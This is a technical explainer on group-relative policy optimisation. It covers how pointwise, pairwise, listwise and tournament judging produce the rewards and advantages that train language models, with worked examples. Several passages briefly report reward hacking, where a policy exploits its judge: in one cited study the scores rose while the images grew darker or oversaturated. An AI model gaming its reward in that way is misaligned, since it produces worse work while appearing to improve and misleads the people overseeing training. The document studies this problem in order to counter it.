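# Listwise, pairwise and pointwise judging in group-relative policy optimisation

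## How group-relative training uses a judge's scores

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training language models. It samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and trains the model to make answers that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe GRPO-style methods as the default way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning.

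*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives a general definition of a policy as the rule by which an agent turns its current state into an action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given a prompt and the text so far. Sampling one token at a time until the model emits a stop signal produces a completion, which is one whole answer. A reward is a number that rates a completion. It normally arrives only once the answer is finished, so *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) treats the entire completion as a single action, without separate rewards along the way.

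In mathematics or programming, a short program can often produce the reward by checking the final answer or running the code. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models on clinical counselling and story writing, where answers can be good or bad but no such program can distinguish them. For these tasks, a judge supplies the reward. The judge may be a language model that reads the answer and writes a verdict, or a reward model trained on human preferences that outputs only a number.

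### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. The current policy samples N completions for each prompt, and these form a group. Murphy gives eight as a common group size. Baldo and colleagues used 32 prompts with 16 completions each, or 512 completions per step, and *DeepSeekMath* used up to 64 per question. Because sampling is random, the completions in a group differ in wording, length and quality, and the policy learns from those differences.

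The judge then assigns a reward to each of the N responses in the group. It may reason at length in text before scoring, but the policy doesn't need to receive any of that reasoning. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used language models to judge both mathematics and open-ended chat. Each verdict contained a reasoning trace and a score, and the optimisation used only the score.

Each completion then gets an advantage, a signed weight that expresses how much better or worse it did than its group. The optimiser applies this advantage to every token in the completion when it updates the policy. The update raises the probability of those tokens in their context if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, with a stronger effect when the advantage is larger in magnitude. Standard GRPO limits these changes by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old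 probability, which leaves little incentive to move that probability far in a single step. It also penalises the policy's distance from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, though many later recipes leave this penalty out. The next step samples new completions from the updated policy, so the judge continually has to score text it has not scored before.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method from which GRPO descends, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* dropped that network and used the group's average reward instead. A baseline is useful because raw rewards make a poor signal. If a judge scores every answer between 0.7 and 0.9, an update on the raw scores pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, including the worst, and the policy improves only because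 the update pushes the better answers up slightly more. Once the average is subtracted, the update pushes below-average answers down. Gao and colleagues restate the classical justification that subtracting the mean reward of the other completions in the group lowers the variance of the update without changing its expected value, as long as each completion's reward depends on that completion alone. A judge that compares completions with one another does not meet that condition.

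### Three formulas for the advantage

Write $r_1, \dots, r_N$ for the rewards in a group, $\bar r$ for their mean and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation. Standard GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, uses

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

The division gives every group the same spread of advantages, whatever the spread of its rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to this. A group whose rewards barely differ has a small $\sigma$, so the division magnifies its advantages, and prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed gain weight at the expense of the rest. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), keeps only the centring:

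$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

Dr. GRPO also removes a second division from the objective, by the length of each completion. Dividing by length reinforces each token of a good answer more when the answer is short, and penalises each token of a bad answer less when the answer is long. In runs on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO kept answers from growing ever longer and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Those runs removed both divisions at once, so they do not isolate the effect of dividing by $\sigma$.

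The third formula belongs to REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an older estimator that Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language models. It compares each completion with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Leaving a completion's own reward out of its baseline makes the baseline independent of the completion under evaluation, and this, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, keeps the estimate of the gradient exactly unbiased. The difference from Dr. GRPO is smaller than it looks. The other rewards sum to $N\bar r - r_i$, and substituting that into the formula gives

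$$A_i = \frac{N}{N-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

RLOO's advantages are therefore Dr. GRPO's multiplied by a constant, as Murphy also derives. For a group of eight, the constant is 8/7, which a small change in the learning rate offsets. For anyone choosing a judge, the important difference among the three formulas is whether they divide by the standard deviation.

### Three formats for the judge

The formats differ in what enters a single call to the judge and what comes out of it.

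In pointwise judging, each call gives the judge the prompt and one completion, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns one score. A group of eight completions needs eight calls. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model in this way, scoring each output separately.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees the prompt and two completions in each call, and returns either the better completion or a score for each. Eight completions form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, which takes 28 calls if the judge sees each pair once. Judges tend to favour one position, so *Reasoning over mathematical objects* presents every pair in both orders, which takes 56 calls. The paper also describes a scheme that takes only 14 calls, by comparing one randomly chosen completion with each of the other seven in both orders. To turn scores into rewards, the paper averages the scores each completion receives over all its comparisons.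 Where the judge only names winners, the usual reward is the win rate, which *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes as the number of groupmates a completion beats divided by $N-1$, where $N$ is the group size.

In listwise judging, the judge receives the prompt and all the completions in the group in one call, and returns a list of scores or a ranking. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), which calls this format groupwise, emphasises that the judge then applies a single standard to all the completions, whereas separate calls may each apply a slightly different one. If the judge returns a ranking, it must be converted into numbers. Li and colleagues give the completion in place $k$ of $N$ the reward $1 - (k-1)/(N-1)$, so the best of eight receives 1, the second 6/7, and the last 0.

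Whatever the format, eight numbers come out at the end, and the advantage formula treats them all alike.

### Shift, scale and spacing

An example with four completions shows which properties of a judge's scores matter. Three judges rank the completions the same way, with one best, two tied in the middle and one worst.

| Judge's scores | Standard GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 0.40, 0, 0, −0.40 | 0.53, 0, 0, −0.53 |
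| 0.52, 0.50, 0.50, 0.48 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 0.02, 0, 0, −0.02 | 0.03, 0, 0, −0.03 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.78, 0.47, 0.47, −1.72 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.15, −0.55 | 0.33, 0.20, 0.20, −0.73 |

For the first row the mean is 0.5 and the deviations from it are 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. Their squares average 0.08, the square root of which is about 0.283, and 0.4 divided by 0.283 is 1.41. (Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four here, which shrinks every standard GRPO entry in the table by the same 13 per cent and alters nothing else.)

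The second judge's scores are the first judge's multiplied by 0.05, plus 0.475, so they barely differ between answers. Standard GRPO still trains the policy exactly as it does with the first judge's scores. *Shop-R1* (2025), a paper on simulating online shoppers, includes a short proof that such changes never matter. If $r' = a r + b$ with $a$ positive, the mean becomes $a\bar r + b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$. Subtracting the mean removes $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $a$. A harsh judge and a lenient one that differ by a fixed amount are therefore interchangeable, as are a scale from 0 to 1 and a scale from 0 to 10. Dr. GRPO and RLOO remove the shift but keep the scale, so the second judge's scores produce an update one twentieth the size of the first judge's. Standard GRPO discards this information about the size of the score differences, and it enlarges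 judge noise along with any real difference between answers.

The third row keeps the answers in the same order, but no shift or rescaling turns 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 into 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1. The two middle answers previously had no effect on the policy, but each now has an advantage of 0.47, so the update promotes them. The best answer's advantage falls by almost half, and the penalty on the worst grows. A judge that scores all decent answers near the top of its scale would produce this pattern, and a policy trained on those scores would learn more about avoiding bad answers than about writing the best ones.

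The gaps between a judge's scores therefore shape the update, and the common statement that only the ranking matters is inexact. It appears, for instance, in OpenPipe's documentation for RULER, a tool that has one judge score a whole group together. The documentation says that because GRPO normalises within the group, "only the relative rankings matter, not absolute values". Absolute values don't matter in standard GRPO in the sense that normalisation removes shifts and rescaling. But RULER passes the judge's scores, which run from 0 to 1, straight to GRPO as rewards, so the gaps between them still affect the update.

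In some cases, only the order of the scores affects the advantages. Gao and colleagues point out that with only two completions in a group, dividing by the standard deviation leaves just the sign of the difference, so the advantages are 1 and −1 however close the scores are. Order is also all that matters when the designer converts scores to ranks before computing advantages. Under the rank formula above, four completions in four distinct places always receive about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. This protects the policy from a judge whose score gaps mean little, but it assumes that the step from first place to second is worth as much as the step from third to last.

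Spacing also affects how much damage a wrong ranking does, and the damage varies greatly from one inversion to another. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine translation, argues that any inversion in the judge's order misleads the policy, which is right about the direction of the error. If the third judge in the table wrongly swaps the best answer with one of the middle two, the best gets an advantage of 0.47 instead of 0.78 and the middle one gets 0.78 instead of 0.47, so the update still promotes both. If it swaps a middle answer with the worst, the decent answer gets −1.72 and the update promotes the bad one.

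### Why accuracy across prompts is not enough

All three formulas subtract a mean computed from one prompt's completions. This removes anything the judge's scores have in common across those completions, including any information about how hard the prompt is or how well the policy handles prompts of that kind. Suppose a judge gives 0.85 to all four answers to an easy question and 0.30 to all four answers to a hard one, and human raters would agree on average. Across many prompts, such a judge looks well calibrated, and its scores may correlate closely with human ratings. But its scores are useless as rewards for GRPO because the standard deviation within each group is zero. The formula would divide zero by zero, and implementations such as the one in *Range-GRPO* (2026) set every advantage to zero.

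*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a version of this for a mixed reward that combines a judge's score for a reasoning trace with a test of whether another model can use the trace to solve the problem. If the judge gives every trace in a group the same score, the expected reward is a shifted and rescaled copy of the probability of passing the test, and the judge's scores have no effect on the ranking. The same holds approximately when the scores are nearly constant, which is a real risk when the traces are fluent text from a single model.

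Measurements by Li and colleagues indicate that most of the variation in a judge's scores can lie between prompts, where GRPO cannot use it. The judge scored 128 pieces of writing against one general set of criteria. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.061 overall, but only 0.026 among answers to the same prompt. Squaring these figures suggests that, roughly, less than a fifth of the variance lay within prompts. When the judge used criteria specific to each prompt, the standard deviation within prompts rose to 0.037. The average score barely changed, from 0.687 to 0.678, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.825, so a check of overall agreement would have shown little difference between them. The sample is small, and a wider spread does not necessarily mean more accurate scores, since noise also widens it.

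The judging format affects how the score differences within a group, which train the policy, are produced. A pointwise judge scores each answer in a separate call, and the differences come from subtracting those scores. Pairwise and listwise judges assess the differences directly by comparing answers in the same call.

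## Pointwise judging, where each completion is scored alone

A pointwise judge sees no other completion to compare with, so its prompt has to define what each score means. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training such judges, gives a full example. Its prompt names six dimensions (instruction following, relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity and safety) and divides a 0-to-10 scale into five bands. A score between 6 and 8, for instance, means a mostly helpful and accurate answer with minor faults, and an unsafe answer can score at most 1. The judge writes a critique, then a number between two tags. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to output only the number, without a critique, its average accuracy on two benchmarks of response pairs fell from 74.0 to 71.6 per cent.

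The training code fills in this prompt for each completion and extracts the number from the reply. Sometimes the reply has no usable number because the judge broke the format or ran out of tokens. The code can repeat the call, but if that also fails, it needs a default score, and a careless choice can distort the whole group. Suppose seven completions score 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90, and the code records the eighth as 0. Standard GRPO then gives the eighth an advantage of −2.63 and the others positive advantages of 0.19 to 0.55. The update penalises the eighth completion for the judge's mistake and reinforces even the worst of the other seven. If the code instead records the mean of the seven valid scores, the eighth completion gets an advantage of zero and has no direct effect on the update.

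### One overall score or a score for each item

The judge can weigh all the criteria itself and return one number, or it can score each criterion so that the code does the weighing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, use both versions as baselines for training a model to write research reports. A language model first wrote five to seven rubric items for each prompt and marked each as critical, important or nice to have. In the first version, the judge reads all the items and returns one score from 0 to 10, which the code divides by ten. In the second, each call covers one completion and one item, and the code combines the results:

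$$r_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_{i,k}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $z_{i,k}$ is completion $i$'s score on item $k$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the weight $w_k$ is 3, 2 or 1 depending on the item's importance. Scoring eight completions takes eight calls in the first version and 40 to 56 in the second.

The extra calls keep the weights fixed. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses judges that must balance several parties' interests, and models a single overall score as a weighted sum whose weights drift from call to call. The same reasoning applies to rubric items, where drifting weights most distort the scores of answers with uneven strengths. If an answer deserves 0.9 on one item and 0.3 on another, a shift in the weights from 50:50 to 60:40 moves its overall score from 0.60 to 0.66. The same shift has no effect on an answer that deserves 0.6 on both.

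GRPO subtracts the group mean, so an item that every completion satisfies contributes nothing to the advantages, however large its weight. An item's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary within the group. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to satisfy the easy or stylistic items first, after which those scores no longer distinguish its answers.

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a judge for generated images. In a single call for each image, the judge writes a checklist of typically 8 to 14 yes-or-no criteria, answers them, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 10. The checklist informs the score but does not determine it, so the judge can still mark an image down for a fault that no criterion covers.

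### Score compression

The main weakness of pointwise scores appears when the completions in a group are about equally good, and completions tend to become more alike as the policy improves. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that plan trips and write research reports, describes groups whose scores all fall in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. It calls this discriminative collapse, or in plainer terms, score compression. The judge's scores for the same completion still vary from one scoring to the next, and this noise does not shrink as the completions become more alike. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation then amplifies the noise.

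Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with trajectories, where a trajectory is an agent's full record of reasoning, tool calls and final answer. They took trajectories that the policy had produced for one query during training, scored each once, and measured how much the scores varied across the group. They then scored each trajectory repeatedly and measured how much its own score varied. The two amounts of variation were similar. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because the figure shows only one example query and the paper's text gives neither the two values nor the number of repetitions.

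The spread of scores within a group already includes the judge's noise, so if it is usually comparable to the spread of repeated scores for one completion, noise accounts for much of it. When the noise is independent of quality, the variance of the observed scores is the variance in true quality plus the variance of the noise. If the two spreads were equal, the variance in true quality would therefore be zero. Suppose the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.030 and repeated scores of one completion have a standard deviation of 0.025. The variances are 0.000900 and 0.000625, which leaves 0.000275, or about 31 per cent of the total, for real differences in quality.

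The paper also counts both randomness in the judge's sampling and a preference for long answers as noise. Repeated scoring reveals the randomness but not the preference, which is a bias because the judge favours long answers every time. This bias adds to the spread of scores within the group and looks like a real difference in quality.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, older OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Repetition noise made up 44.7 per cent of the variance in scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so a single score has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The other 55.3 per cent came from differences between questions, which GRPO's baseline removes. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined several candidate answers to each prompt and found that only 26 per cent of the variance in the judge's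 scores was among candidates for the same prompt. Within prompts, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the reference scores.

However, judge noise is not always the main source of variation in scores. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used the majority verdict of three judges and found that generating new answers moved a model's score 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as judging the same answers again. These figures are for whole-benchmark scores, so they do not give the ratio for a single group, but they suggest that a panel can be fairly steady. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, judge error harms GRPO when the noise on a single response is large relative to the true differences between responses in the group. A designer can estimate this ratio before training by scoring a few groups several times.

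Scores can also bunch because of how a judge uses its scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared eleven judges with human raters on four sets of essays. On two sets, every judge squeezed the range of quality into a narrower range of scores. A third set showed no such effect, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the typical judge stretched the range. Standard GRPO cancels any change of scale, so squeezing alone is harmless. It does harm when the noise stays the same size while the score gaps due to quality shrink, or when rounding gives different answers the same score.

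### The case for scoring completions separately

Despite this weakness, pointwise judging remains attractive because the number of judge calls grows in proportion to the group size. Doubling a group from 8 to 16 completions doubles the calls from 8 to 16, whereas the number of pairs rises from 28 to 120. Bai and colleagues choose pointwise rewards largely for this reason, since larger groups let the policy explore more varied outputs. Comparing each completion with only a few others takes less computation than comparing every pair, but, as they point out, the reward then depends on which others are chosen. In reinforcement learning runs by Song and colleagues, with judges built on the same 32-billion-parameter model, judging took 210 seconds per training step with their pointwise judge and 560 with RM-R1, a pairwise judge.

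Separate scoring also saves time because the judge can start before the group is complete. Bai and colleagues send finished images to the judge in batches while the policy generates the next ones. If each of ten batches takes 60 seconds to generate and 40 seconds to judge, running the two stages in turn takes 1,000 seconds. Overlapping them takes 640 seconds if they run on separate hardware. A listwise judge has to wait for the last completion in the group.

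A pointwise score does not depend on the other completions in the group, so it meets the condition for an unbiased baseline. The order of presentation cannot affect it either. Avoiding order effects matters most with small judges. When Bai and colleagues swapped the order of two images, one 9-billion-parameter model gave inconsistent verdicts on 54.7 per cent of pairs.

Absolute scores also show when a whole group is bad. A pointwise judge can score all eight completions below 2, whereas a ranking always puts one first, even if all eight are useless. GRPO discards this information when it subtracts the group's mean score, and still promotes the best of the eight. To benefit from it, the training code must use the raw scores separately, for example by skipping groups that fall below a threshold. The raw scores also help developers track progress. Yang and colleagues could not use the reward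 curve from their tournaments to tell whether training had converged, because each completion's reward depended on the others it faced.

However, the score level is only meaningful for a particular judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges' average severity differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the score range on essays where two trained human raters differed by at most 1 per cent. A threshold that suits one judge may reject nearly every completion when another judge scores them. A rising score curve can also be misleading if the policy is learning to exploit the judge's preferences.

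### Averaging repeated scores

The simplest way to reduce noise is to score each completion several times and take the mean. If the errors are independent, averaging $n$ scores divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so eight calls would reduce a standard deviation of 0.60 points to about 0.21. Song and colleagues tested this on benchmarks in which the judge should give the better of two responses the higher score. Their 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 77.2 per cent accuracy with one call per response, 79.6 with two and 81.4 with eight. From one call to eight, the share of tied pairs fell from 8.2 to 0.47 per cent. Because a tie already counted as half right, breaking ties could account for at most just under four points of the 4.2-point gain.

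Averaging repeated scores removes much of the saving in compute. Scoring each of eight completions eight times takes 64 calls, more than the 56 that a pairwise judge needs to compare every pair in both orders. The judge's replies must also be sampled with some randomness, as in these tests, or every call will return much the same score.

Averaging repeated scores from one judge does not remove that judge's bias. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, scored the same outputs ten times with one judge and also compared three judges. The standard deviation across one judge's runs was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric, while the standard deviation across judges was 0.100 to 0.221. Most of the disagreement was therefore systematic, and more calls to the same judge would not remove it. Averaging over different judges can reduce biases peculiar to one judge, but not those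 they share.

### Scoring by expected value

The code can compute an expected score from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score, rather than using only the score the judge writes. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.3, 8 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.2, the expected score is 7.9. Another completion might have an expected score of 8.1, so the method can separate two completions that would both usually receive an 8. It takes one call per completion, but it requires access to the judge's token probabilities and a scale on which each score is a single token.

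The method removes less noise than it seems to when the judge writes a critique first. Song and colleagues express the probability of a critique $c$ and score $s$, given a prompt $x$ and response $y$, as

$$p(c, s \mid x, y) = p(c \mid x, y)\, p(s \mid x, y, c).$$

The expected value averages over the second factor only. A different critique could lead to different probabilities, and averaging over critiques still takes several calls. Song and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all use the score that the judge writes, so their experiments do not measure how much the expected value would help.

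### Normalising rubric items separately

When the judge scores items individually, the code can normalise each item's scores within the group before combining them. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), one of the baselines in *Tournament-GRPO*, does this with multiple rewards. The normalisation stops an item with widely spread scores from dominating the combined score.

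Suppose four completions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for accuracy, and 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88 for clarity. If the code adds the raw scores, accuracy alone determines the order. If it normalises each item first, the advantages for accuracy are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, those for clarity are the reverse, and with equal weights they cancel out. This is right if the small differences in clarity are real and matter as much as the large ones in accuracy. If they are only judge noise, the noise cancels a clear signal. Normalising each item first is therefore risky for items on which nearly all completions do well. The training evidence is mixed. In the main runs by Yang and colleagues, GDPO did worse than standard GRPO with item scores after one epoch and better after two.

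### Training a pointwise judge on preferences

A judge that scores completions one at a time can still learn from comparisons. People find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to score each consistently, so preference data is cheaper to collect. In *IRPM*, the judge under training scores the preferred response four times and the rejected one four times, each time in a separate call. Each score for the preferred response earns a reward of 1 if it exceeds the rejected response's mean score by a set margin, and −1 otherwise. Scores for the rejected response earn 1 if they fall below the preferred response's mean by the same margin. GRPO then trains the judge on these rewards.

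Song and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives, using the same 32-billion-parameter base model and about 21,000 preference pairs. Across two benchmarks, the pointwise judge averaged 77.1 per cent accuracy, close to the 77.7 of a pairwise judge and above the 71.6 of a conventional reward model that outputs only a number. But the team had removed pairs in which one response was at best slightly better, because training on them lowered accuracy. Completions from a single policy often differ only slightly, so this result may not hold within a GRPO group.

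Bai and colleagues trained their image judge on roughly 4,000 pairs, deliberately including close ones, and rewarded it in a similar way. Both teams also found that a smoother reward based on the Bradley–Terry model fails. The model is a standard way to turn the gap between two scores into a probability of preference, and the reward rises as the gap widens. Bai and colleagues found that it pushed the scores of preferred images towards the top of the scale and those of rejected images towards the bottom, even after the judge had the order right. In Song and colleagues' version, training collapsed. A threshold avoids this because the judge earns no extra reward for widening the gap beyond the margin.

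Preference training raised the image judge's accuracy on one image-editing benchmark from 53.0 to 58.2 per cent. Over 300 steps of training an image-editing model, the standard deviation of rewards within groups fell by 14.9 per cent with this judge and by 50.5 per cent with EditScore-72B, a pointwise judge eight times its size. Bai and colleagues did not score the same images repeatedly during these runs, so some of the remaining spread may be noise. The two editing models ended with nearly equal benchmark scores.

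## Pairwise judging, from win rates to tournaments

A pairwise judge gives verdicts on pairs, but GRPO needs one reward for each completion, so the designer must choose which pairs to judge and how to combine the verdicts. Judging every pair yields the most information but takes the most judge calls, and the alternatives give up some of that information to make fewer calls. Each comparison takes one call, or two if the judge sees the pair in both orders to offset a preference for one position.

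### Judging every pair

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) judged every pair of images when training text-to-image models in *Pref-GRPO*. With pointwise reward models, they had found that scores rose while the images got worse. One reward model made the images unnaturally dark, and another made the colours oversaturated. They attribute this to the score compression that Zhang and colleagues also describe, and argue that picking the better of two images close in quality is more reliable than giving each a well-calibrated score.

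Their judge picks the better image in each pair, and an image's reward is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,i \succ j\,]$$

Here $i \succ j$ means the judge prefers image $i$ to image $j$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The win rates then replace scores in the standard GRPO formula.

If every comparison has exactly one winner, a group's wins add up to $N(N-1)/2$ and the average win rate is 1/2. A completion therefore gets a positive advantage only if it beats more than half of its groupmates. If the verdicts also contain no preference cycle, the completion in place $k$ beats the $N-k$ completions below it. Its win rate is $(N-k)/(N-1)$, which equals the rank reward $1-(k-1)/(N-1)$. Eight completions in strict order always receive advantages of 1.53, 1.09, 0.65, 0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53.

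Those eight numbers are the same whether the completions differ greatly or hardly at all. *Pref-GRPO* counts the wider spread of win rates as a benefit, but standard GRPO rescales every group to the same spread, so any benefit has to come from better verdicts or from the even spacing. Judging every pair requires $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or 28 for a group of eight, but it limits the effect of a single mistake. One wrong verdict moves one win from one completion to another, which shifts each of their advantages by about 0.44.

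In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same reward for language models. They count wins without dividing by $N-1$ and multiply the count by a constant $\alpha$ of 0.1, so rewards in a group of eight run from 0 to 0.7. To make the verdicts more consistent, they can ask the judge about each pair several times and take the majority. With eight votes per pair, the group's 28 pairs require 224 calls. The method as described compares every pair, so its computation grows with the square of the group size. The paper instead gives it as proportional to $m \log m$ for $m$ completions, which would fit a sorting procedure.

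In standard GRPO, the constant $\alpha$ would cancel out if the win count were the only reward. But for policies that reason before answering, $\alpha$ matters because the code adds a format reward of 1 for completions with the required structure. Performance was stable for $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.5 and declined above 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that large factors amplify noise, but normalisation removes a common factor from the noise too. If those runs included the format reward, a likelier explanation is that a large $\alpha$ made the win count outweigh the format reward.

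### Comparison with an anchor

Comparing each completion only with a shared reference, called an anchor, takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair in the group. In ArenaRL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, the policy generates the anchor by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step. For a group of eight, the policy samples the other seven completions with some randomness. The judge compares each of them with the anchor in both orders and scores both completions. The code averages the anchor's scores over its seven comparisons, then ranks all eight completions by score. This takes 7 comparisons instead of 28.

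Resolution suffers because the judge never compares two sampled completions directly. If one scores 8.1 against the anchor and another scores 7.9, their order depends on scores from separate judge calls. This is close to pointwise judging, except that both calls contain the same reference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme measures how far a completion outperforms the anchor but can miss small differences between two sampled completions.

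A reward based only on which output won loses more information. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the e-commerce company Shopee, describes a judge that compares each output with a reference answer where one is available. The reward is 1 if the output is at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise. If three of eight completions pass, standard GRPO gives each of the three an advantage of 1.29 and each of the other five −0.77, so an excellent answer gets the same advantage as one that barely matched the reference.

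Additional anchors restore some resolution. In the anchor-guided variant of *RRC*, the reward is $\alpha$ times the number of anchors a completion beats, so eight anchors allow nine different rewards. But for a group of $N$ completions, this variant takes fewer comparisons than judging every pair only if there are fewer than $(N-1)/2$ anchors. With eight anchors, the group must therefore have more than 17 completions. The main experiments used eight completions and eight anchors, which requires 64 comparisons, while judging every pair would require 28.

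With an 8-billion-parameter judge, a reasoning policy and no voting, the anchor-guided variant scored 39.4 per cent on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2, against 38.7 for all pairs. On ArenaHardV2, a set of difficult user queries, it scored 11.0 against 9.0. The anchor-guided variant also used more comparisons, so these results do not show that anchors give a better reward for the same number of comparisons. Results improved as the number of anchors grew, but levelled off or fell slightly by 256. Wang and colleagues suspect that so many anchors from one model become repetitive.

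ArenaRL's greedy anchor comes from the current policy and improves along with it, whereas *RRC* takes its anchors from a fixed reference policy. Wang and colleagues prefer a fixed policy because it keeps the standard of comparison constant during training. But the policy being trained can become much better than a fixed anchor. If each completion independently beats a single anchor 95 per cent of the time, all eight completions win in about 66 per cent of groups, and a win-or-lose reward gives the policy nothing to learn from in those groups. Using several anchors of uneven quality would postpone this problem. Replacing old anchors with stronger ones would too, but the standard would no longer be fixed.

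### Seeded single elimination

In a knockout tournament, completions compete in pairs, with the winner of each match advancing and the loser dropping out. Eight completions play seven matches, made up of four quarter-finals, two semi-finals and a final. ArenaRL ranks completions by how far they get, and orders those that lose in the same round by their average scores. It then converts the ranks into rewards with the rank formula.

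The first round fixes the sign of all eight advantages. Its four losers can finish no higher than fifth, and fifth place earns a reward of 3/7, below the group's mean of 1/2. A random draw makes this unfair even if the judge never errs, because good completions can eliminate each other. Each of the six possible pairs among the best four completions has a one-in-seven chance of meeting in the first round. As a result, an average of 0.86 completions from the best four end up with a negative advantage, and the same number from the worst four end up with a positive one.

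Zhang and colleagues address this by seeding the bracket. They first run the anchor comparisons described above, rank the completions by the results, and pair the strongest seed with the weakest. Seeding takes $N-1$ comparisons and the bracket another $N-1$, for a total of 14 in a group of eight.

In this invented example of the whole procedure, the scores are out of 10 and averaged over both orders. The greedy anchor is the sixth seed.

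| Seed | Seeding score | Quarter-final | Semi-final | Final | Place | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | beats 8, 8.0–5.0 | beats 5, 7.9–6.9 | beats 3, 7.8–7.5 | 1st | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 7.8 | beats 7, 7.7–5.7 | loses to 3, 7.4–7.6 | | 3rd | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 7.5 | beats 6, 7.4–6.4 | beats 2, 7.6–7.4 | loses to 1, 7.5–7.8 | 2nd | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 7.0 | loses to 5, 6.8–7.1 | | | 5th | 0.43 | −0.22 |
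| 5 | 6.7 | beats 4, 7.1–6.8 | loses to 1, 6.9–7.9 | | 4th | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 6 (anchor) | 6.2 | loses to 3, 6.4–7.4 | | | 6th | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| 7 | 5.5 | loses to 2, 5.7–7.7 | | | 7th | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| 8 | 4.8 | loses to 1, 5.0–8.0 | | | 8th | 0.00 | −1.53 |

Seeds 2 and 5 both lose in the semi-finals. Over all their matches, including seeding, seed 2 averages 7.6 and seed 5 averages 6.9, so seed 2 takes third place. The same rule orders the four quarter-final losers, whose averages are 6.9 for seed 4, 6.2 for the anchor, 5.6 for seed 7 and 4.9 for seed 8.

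Seeds 4 and 5 have the same average score, but a single match decided by 0.3 points gives one a positive advantage and the other a negative one. A wrong verdict against a strong completion would do more harm. If the judge had wrongly eliminated seed 1 in the quarter-final, that completion could have finished no higher than fifth, and its advantage would have fallen from 1.53 to −0.22 or lower.

The bracket also leaves most pairs unjudged. Any match the anchor plays in the bracket repeats one from the seeding, so the 14 comparisons cover at most 13 of the 28 pairs. The rounds have to run in sequence, so eight completions need four stages, counting the seeding, whereas a judge with enough hardware can compare all 28 pairs at once.

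### Double elimination and the Swiss system

In double elimination, a completion that loses once continues in a separate bracket and drops out only after a second defeat. For one of eight completions to win, the other seven must each lose twice, which takes 14 matches, or 15 if the winner has also lost once. This already uses up the seeded bracket's match budget, so Zhang and colleagues start double elimination from a random draw. A good completion can survive one unlucky pairing or mistaken verdict, but not two, and many of the early matches serve to correct a draw that seeding would have improved.

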